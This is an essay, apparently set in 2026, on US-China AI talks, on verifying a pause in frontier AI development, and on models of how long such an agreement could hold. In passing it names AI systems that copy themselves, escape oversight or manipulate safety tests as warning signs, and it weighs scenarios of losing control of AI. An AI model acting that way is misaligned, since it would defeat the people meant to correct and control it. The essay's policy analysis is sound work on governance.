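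China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing, but the United States issued no matching statement at first. After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of what the two countries agreed. The seventh item establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the list does not link this to AI. None of the eight items limits how either country may train or use a model.

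The American account matches on substance. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also claimed that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026). Xinhua's list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout.

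Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel, but only one confirms the new name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs and says the one-page Chinese statement gives few details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable. Neither government's account defines an incident, so an American official would have to guess whether a case like the Medicare breach qualified.

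### Shenzhen in November

The evidence for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November is weaker. The clearest account comes from a television interview that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

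The broader of those two rules would cover a drone that chooses its own target, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries, while the narrower one might allow both. Neither specifies what a person has to do, and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is barely involved in each decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

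BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Bessent's account mentions human involvement and other safeguards for military use, which may be the same guardrails. Treating the guardrails as agreed policy would be unwise until one of the governments says what they are.

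At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's opposition to global rules makes a treaty with many members less likely while he is in office, but it doesn't rule out a deal between the two countries.

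### From narrow bans to a full pause

Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of Amodei's three steps. He ranks the possible agreements by difficulty, from bans on narrow dangerous uses of AI to a full pause. The table shows what each end of that range would require, with two intermediate kinds of agreement that Carnegie and Wagman propose.

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Hardest part to check |
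|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | That models refuse to help with, say, biological weapons, or that military systems leave certain decisions to people | Military software, which outsiders cannot see and its owner can change overnight |
| Exchange of safety tests and warnings | That the other side tested its best model and reported the result honestly | Models that a company uses only internally |
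| A slowdown when agreed warning signs appear | Capability, growth in compute and AI's share of the research inside each company | Whether a sign has really appeared |
| Full pause | That declared chips are idle or run only approved models, and that no hidden capacity exists | Small undeclared clusters |

Ranking the agreements by how easy they are to verify changes the order. Each government would give up little by agreeing to ban AI-controlled nuclear launches, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but neither could inspect the other's command system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. It considers checks on data centres more workable, if governments install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides have verified.

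The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is therefore poor preparation for a pause. It may reduce the risk of war, but it gives inspectors nothing to practise on. An agreement to report all training runs above 10^26 FLOP would let both countries test much of the equipment a pause needs, without restricting anyone.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions on AI safety, published the joint paper by Shih and colleagues. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They draw on past cooperation between countries and examine how a government could turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that somebody can check. For example, inspectors could not verify a promise to "develop AI responsibly", but they could test the claim that a particular data centre ran no training job above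 10^24 FLOP in October.

The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regards them as complementary. Oversight would include audits and staff interviews, proof-based verification would use zero-knowledge proofs, and infrastructure-based verification would use network taps and power meters. An inspector who distrusts a company's records could compare them with the power meter readings.

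Shih and colleagues want more research and discussions with public authorities and the engineers who would use the methods. They say the methods vary in maturity, and they don't present the paper as a plan for a pause. Their interest in joint development makes sense, because equipment that one country designs alone may look like a spying device to the other.

There is independent Chinese interest in this approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without exposing a model's weights or data. An American inspector would want much the same, so the two sides' experts may disagree less than their governments do.

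### How two rivals measured each other's bombs

Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as a case in which intense rivals worked together on verification and made arms control easier. The experiment built on an existing treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

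Part of the dispute was about rock. Seismologists estimated the size of a distant explosion roughly from

magnitude = constant + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant depends on local geology. The ground under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the ground under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. If an analyst's constant is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal Soviet test of 120 kilotons would then look like an illegal test of 300 kilotons.

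American negotiators wanted to measure explosions on the spot, with a cable in a second hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses show how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic measurements. In 1988 the two sides tried both methods on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for another on 14 September.

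The experiment showed that foreign scientists could work at the most secret sites without disaster, though it left some technical arguments unsettled. In June 1990 the governments signed new verification rules that allowed cable measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December. Much of this progress was due to better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, since the two countries had already accepted on-site inspections in a 1987 missile treaty.

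In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which continued for decades. War on the Rocks notes that these were the tests that needed intrusive checks. The Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

Something like the 1988 experiment would be possible for AI. Each country could host the other's engineers at one data centre that uses a public model and serves no customers. The hosts would run a series of jobs, including some training disguised as ordinary use, and the visitors would try to tell which jobs were training from traffic and power readings. If the visitors classified all of 20 jobs correctly, their true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 300 jobs, all classified correctly, the upper limit would be about 1%.

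The comparison with nuclear testing fails in several ways. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away by its seismic waves, but they can't reliably detect a training run. Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, whereas most AI chips belong to companies, which would have to admit foreign engineers. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capability over time, while a limit in kilotons always allows the same explosive yield. Finally, the scientists in 1988 had an agreed limit to measure against, and AI training has none. An AI experiment could show that inspectors can recognise training, but it wouldn't show whether either government would ever limit it.

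### Mistrust, chips and the White House

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an agreement on AI arms control. The two governments still have no binding limits, even after the September summit.

Chinese suspicion makes progress harder. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. They were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new rules would test the improvement in relations.

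Export controls are awkward for supporters of a pause. They help preserve the American lead, which gives Washington some time to slow down, but they also persuade Chinese officials that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, and encourage China to make chips that no American registry would record. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it may buy with a licence because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

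Salib argues that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing. This might work if China believed it would get something lasting in return. But China could apply pressure of its own. After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products.

The White House shows no wish to slow AI development. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump's preferred domestic policy, the White House Accord, leaves companies to police themselves, and he would find it hard to offer Beijing limits he has not imposed at home. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei calls the chance that China would join a global pause "very low" but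 says "we should try". He opposes a pause by the United States alone.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much a lead in AI is worth. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If it would not, both governments could accept more risk to reach an agreement.

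### Wagman's case for a pact without trust

Wagman accepts that the United States and China will not trust each other or agree about privacy, censorship and military power. She thinks they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe, because neither benefits from a model that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) similarly describes the major powers as beginning to agree on the worst dangers.

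Under Wagman's pact, the United States and China would slow or stop specified kinds of AI development if early warning signs showed capabilities advancing faster than safeguards. There would be no permanent limit on the pace of development. The two governments would choose the signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in the use of chips. Wagman wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side prefers to comply.

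The two conditions are linked. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully, and inspectors have a chance p of catching it in time to prevent that gain. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

penalty > G × (1 − p) / p

If inspections have an 80% chance of catching a violation, a penalty worth a quarter of the possible gain is enough to deter it. At 50%, the penalty has to equal the gain, and at 20% it has to be four times as large. A modest penalty could therefore work even if inspections are imperfect.

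The argument is strongest when winning would bring a few months' commercial advantage. If a government believes that winning would give it lasting control over its rival, G is so large that no sanction can match it. Detection also has to come within the breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks a pause needs to reach a dangerous or decisive capability. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

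Wagman's own field moves much more slowly. She chaired the Risk Group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose member governments review each other's controls on money laundering and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks treat a listed country with more caution, so governments that distrust one another still have a reason to comply. But each country's full reviews are years apart. A pact on AI would need continuous monitoring and penalties both governments had agreed on beforehand, because they could hardly negotiate them in a month.

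## Whether to prepare first or pause first

Wagman's pact would need monitoring and agreed penalties from its first day, and neither exists yet. Many supporters of a pause therefore want governments to build the capacity to halt AI development before they call a pause. Others would stop frontier development now and build that capacity during the pause. Amodei rejects a pause either way and wants companies to slow down but keep working.

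### The case for preparing first

The argument has four premises:

1. If a pause begins before governments can enforce it, it will probably be partial. Some countries will stay out, or some kinds of work will continue.
2. Nobody can verify a partial pause well, and developers may catch up very quickly when it ends. It could therefore leave the world in more danger than no pause.
3. Some of the missing parts take years to build. Off-switches in chips, for example, would probably not cover 90% of the world's AI computing power before 2031.
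4. Building the parts commits nobody to a pause, so people who disagree about when to stop can build them together.

If all four are true, governments should start building now and order a pause only when they can enforce it.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, examined the first two premises a few months after the 2023 open letter. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause on making general-purpose models more capable, on building more chips for large training runs, and on developing algorithms that would help with either. But he feared that campaigning for such a pause would produce something much weaker, such as a ban in a few countries or a law full of loopholes. The ban might only send researchers to other countries. The law would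 depend on companies' honesty, so careless companies would take the lead once careful ones stopped.

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for a halt was missing, but that countries should keep the option open by building the ability to agree on a halt, verify it and enforce it. He also admitted that "off-switch" is an awkward name, because people hear it as a plan to shut down all AI.

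Karnofsky thought that far more people would support a conditional pause than an immediate one. People who consider the dangers remote, expect safety research to keep up, or care more about staying ahead of other countries could all accept that certain findings would justify stopping. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls creating the ability to slow down "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who admits humanity's survival might depend on slowing down, but opposes building the means to do so, is in effect planning to die if it does.

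The third and fourth premises are good reasons to start preparing now, but not to keep training in the meantime. The case for delaying a pause depends on the first two premises, and mostly on the claim that a partial pause could be worse than none.

### Catch-up after a partial pause

Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years but lets companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. If the number of chips a company owns doubles every nine months, it will have about 6.3 times as many when the ban ends. If training also becomes three times as efficient every year, each chip will achieve nine times as much. The company's first run after the ban could achieve what would have taken about 57 times as much compute before the ban. Without the ban, the company would probably have made the same progress in several steps and could have studied a new model after each one.

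A more complete pause leaves much less to catch up on. If governments also stopped chip production and held efficiency gains to 10% a year, the same run would have only a 1.2-fold advantage.

Karnofsky expected this kind of "unpause" to bring extraordinarily fast progress and a fiercer international race. It could begin if companies found a training method the ban didn't cover, officials accepted weak safety measures, or people decided that the pause's supporters had raised a false alarm. In each case the pause would collapse before anyone had made the next models safe. If the authorities keep their powers to the end, they can lift the limits in stages and prevent most of the sudden acceleration.

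Karnofsky thought some partial pauses could be good. His example was an American law that would ban training runs above the level of the best existing models until science could show how large the risks were. He thought it would probably be good even if international enforcement had made no progress, domestic enforcement was weak, and chips, algorithms and post-training were all exempt. Such a law would show other countries that the United States took the threat seriously, which might make the remaining steps easier. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy.

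He had little confidence in either judgement. Both pauses would start without most of the systems needed to carry them out. The main difference is that the law would have broad public support and would probably last.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate the danger that AI escapes control, that someone misuses it, that it leads to war between great powers, and that the world gets stuck with a harmful regime.

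| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the capacity to halt together and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
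| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states keep AI weak by threatening to attack each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the first row describes a successful halt. They list "difficult to implement" among the halt's disadvantages and say it is not a complete strategy, since the world would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards. An attempt that failed halfway could lead to one of the other three scenarios, probably with more hostility than before.

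The table supports a halt more than waiting for one. Barnett and Scher put the off-switch first largely because they saw too little political will for a halt in May 2025. They thought world leaders could decide to build the off-switch the next day, though the work would probably take months or more. They also say governments would want much of the off-switch anyway, for example to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

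### The case for pausing now

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, argues that waiting is dangerous because nobody knows how close dangerous models are. A government can lift a pause that came too early, but it may not get another chance if it waits too long.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's version of this order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, based on either the project's own plan or MIRI's draft agreement. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

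A US pause could help the talks significantly. If the US government had made its own companies pause at some cost, China would find it harder to dismiss American concern about safety as a way to hold China back.

The plan also has a deadline, since the project expects China to catch up in about a year. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about that long, even though its drafters could reuse much of an earlier treaty.

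A company could also stop without waiting for its government. In the autumn Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people who are building something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason to continue. He also noted that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the two differ less in practice than they appear to.

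Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a milder version in which one company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to safety research and products. If no one followed, it would resume. The company could define the pause by its existing teams and projects, so it wouldn't first need a definition that suited all its rivals. Irving thinks this may be easier than a promise to stop if others do, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do.

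The weak point is that rivals would know the company planned to resume and could wait for it to do so. Even so, in a trial of a month or two, the company would lose only a small part of its lead and would learn whether anyone else was willing to stop.

### What an early pause could do without

A pause that starts immediately needs no trigger. If it covers only American companies, it also needs no treaty, and US government inspectors can read the code instead of relying on equipment that hides it from them. The companies' engineers can stop the training runs, so off-switches can be added to chips later. The government could probably also leave research unrestricted for about six months.

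The pause would still need a lasting legal basis and a definition that covers post-training as well as pretraining. Above all, it would need conditions for resuming, because without them it is likely to end in the kind of collapse Karnofsky feared.

An early pause might even speed up some of the preparation. Very few engineers work on equipment for verifying AI training, and a pause would leave thousands of skilled people at frontier companies with less to do, so some of them could move to this work.

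A longer pause would need much more preparation. It would need verification equipment once China joined, and after several years it would also need restrictions on research or lower compute limits. The United States could reasonably pause first for several months and prepare during that time, but a ten-year pause that began without most of these preparations would probably fail.

### When preparation becomes an excuse

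People who don't want a pause can always say that the world isn't ready for one, but putting it off has not produced the preparation. The 2023 open letter called for governments to track large pools of compute. More than three years later, companies have kept training models without a pause, and no registry covers the world's AI chips.

Companies' promises have a similar weakness. *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic said it would "take actions" to help build systems for a credible pause, without giving specifics. Karnofsky had hoped that companies' own policies would at least establish that some conditions justify stopping, and that regulators would treat those policies as a minimum. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, which has already weakened that minimum.

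Alexander wants to keep open a plan that postpones the pause as long as possible. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises this "Plan C":

1. The companies that care most about safety race ahead and widen their lead.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They use the lead to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

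Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalist race, in which the people who consider themselves the good side must win. Any rival can reason the same way about itself. He would rather judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and if everyone adopted Plan C, nobody would slow down until the end.

The plan also needs someone to recognise the critical moment before it passes. METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for faster research, even with a team inside the company. If the companies pause even a few months late, the pause may no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

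A deadline would make it harder to use preparation as an excuse for delaying a pause. For example, a law could require a chip registry and a trained inspection team by a certain month, and stop further increases in training compute if they were late. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the work.

### Slowing down without a pause

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, particularly in medicine, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

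The first reason would lose most of its force if China agreed to pause too, and the second counts mainly against a long pause. The real disagreement is over the third. Amodei thinks the risk depends on developers' choices, and that good choices can make it very small. He also thinks a careful company can lead others to adopt its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works best for a company in the lead, though he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

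Lifland answers that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough, even if AI does much of the safety research.

Anthropic has taken two steps to slow itself down. The larger was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Amodei's account quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second step, which he calls an experiment, is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He proposes a legally required wait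 of 60 to 90 days for every company, which an agency could extend.

Forecasters think these measures would delay dangerous AI only slightly. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. The company's other research continues during the delay.

A 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

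*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model, so its result is not independent. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

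Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He assumes that six more generations of Claude lead to a model nobody can control, so delaying each one by 14 days gains 84 days in total. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the 60 to 90 days unless competitors must do the same.

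The figure of six generations is a guess, and Amodei presents the 14 days as only a small first step. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post. But even the longer wait would give governments only a few extra months to prepare for a pause.

### Fears of a permanent pause

Some people oppose a pause because they think AI development might never restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapidly growing investment drives most current progress, and that a pause would scare investors away and cause an "AI winter". The field would then advance only as chips gradually improved. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would die without the cures it might bring.

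In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again.

Grace seems closer to the truth for a pause of a year or two. Most plans let companies keep selling their existing models, so data centres would stay open and much of the income would continue. Investors who had paid for rapid growth could still lose a lot of money, and the next funding round might be much smaller. A pause seems more likely to become permanent for political reasons, for example if a treaty lets any one country block resumption.

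The tools built for a pause, such as a registry of every large computer, remote control over chips and automated searches of researchers' files, could also help a government silence its critics. Barnett and Scher admit that an off-switch could serve authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and shared enforcement can reduce the danger. They still rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium, the same as for AI development with little regulation.

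Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power, and about giving ground to authoritarian states. Stopping everyone, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier than ending the pause safely, which also requires an institution to examine new models and approve further progress, or "green-light" it. That institution might need participants to share algorithms and other secrets, and it could gradually become the place where the world's most powerful AI gets built. Creating it to keep the pause from becoming permanent could therefore concentrate power further.

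This objection applies more strongly to long preparation than to a short early pause, because preparation would create the surveillance tools even if nobody ever ordered a stop. Someone who shared Carlsmith's concerns could still support inspecting the largest data centres, which would affect few people, and leave remote control over chips until last.

### Gan's agreement clock

Whether to prepare or pause first also depends on breakout time, or how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how breakout time changes during a pause. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which stop improving their AI models for up to 36 months.

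**The follower's catch-up.** The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. With constant research speed,

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the progress from copying divided by the progress from the follower's own research, at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. Gan's follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the rate of copying to match them.

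During the pause, neither country trains stronger models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts with the same visible gap but more chips, so its breakout time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

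**The secret advance.** Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer at 3.2. If inspectors expose the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. With a chance p of exposure, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%.

A shorter breakout time gives inspectors less time, so they must search harder to keep the same 32% chance. The burden of inspections on each country starts at 0.86 on Gan's scale and doubles whenever the breakout time halves. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile for either once the burden exceeds 1.5. The burden reaches that level in month 18.9, when the breakout time has fallen to 6.9 months.

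Gan tests two ways to extend the agreement. In one, both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it. In his simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. Cooperation is then worth slightly more and cheating is less tempting, so the agreement holds until month 25.5. In the other, monitoring costs half as much and the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then only about four months of the pause remain, and a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the planned restart, so the model no longer applies.

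### Which assumptions drive the result

| Change to Gan's model | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The other country needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
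| The leader would win 60% of the control in an open race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | It never holds |

The length of full-speed development hardly affects the result, which depends on almost every other assumption. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost for illustration. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

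The standard of deterrence is also low. A 32% chance of exposure makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of going undetected. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost neither country would pay for that much even on the first day.

A more basic assumption is that the follower gains something decisive just by overtaking the paused leader. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but after the leader restarts, it is still the leader that first builds AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

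Gan's finding that countries have less time to respond as a pause goes on is more reliable than the estimate of when the agreement would fail. It held in every version Gan tried that gave the countries some time to respond. That time shrinks because compute grows, so limiting new chips would make it shrink more slowly. If the world's compute doubles every nine months instead of six, the agreement should last somewhat longer than Gan calculates. But the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, about three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement holds.

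The model also gives some support to an early pause. If both countries race, Gan's scenario ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the figure falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a 12-month pause by both. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7%. These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the risk and on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower's project stays dangerous after that, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

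A rule like Amodei's waiting period does worse in the same scenario. If only the leader's researchers have to use older models, the risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the follower nearly catches up with the leader just when both have very powerful AI. (The risk falls slightly, from 99% to 97%, if finishing first doesn't end the danger.) Limiting capability research to 5% of compute and giving 25% to safety lowers the risk to 41%, because that rule slows the leader throughout instead of mainly at the end.

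A leader that pauses alone for 12 months has no lead left at the end. Gan's agreement between two countries with equal capability and compute holds for only 12.4 months even if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to win, and never holds if a six-month lead is enough. China would still have fewer chips than the United States, which would help the agreement hold. But if the United States paused first, each month it spent developing verification methods would use up part of the lead that makes an agreement easier to keep.
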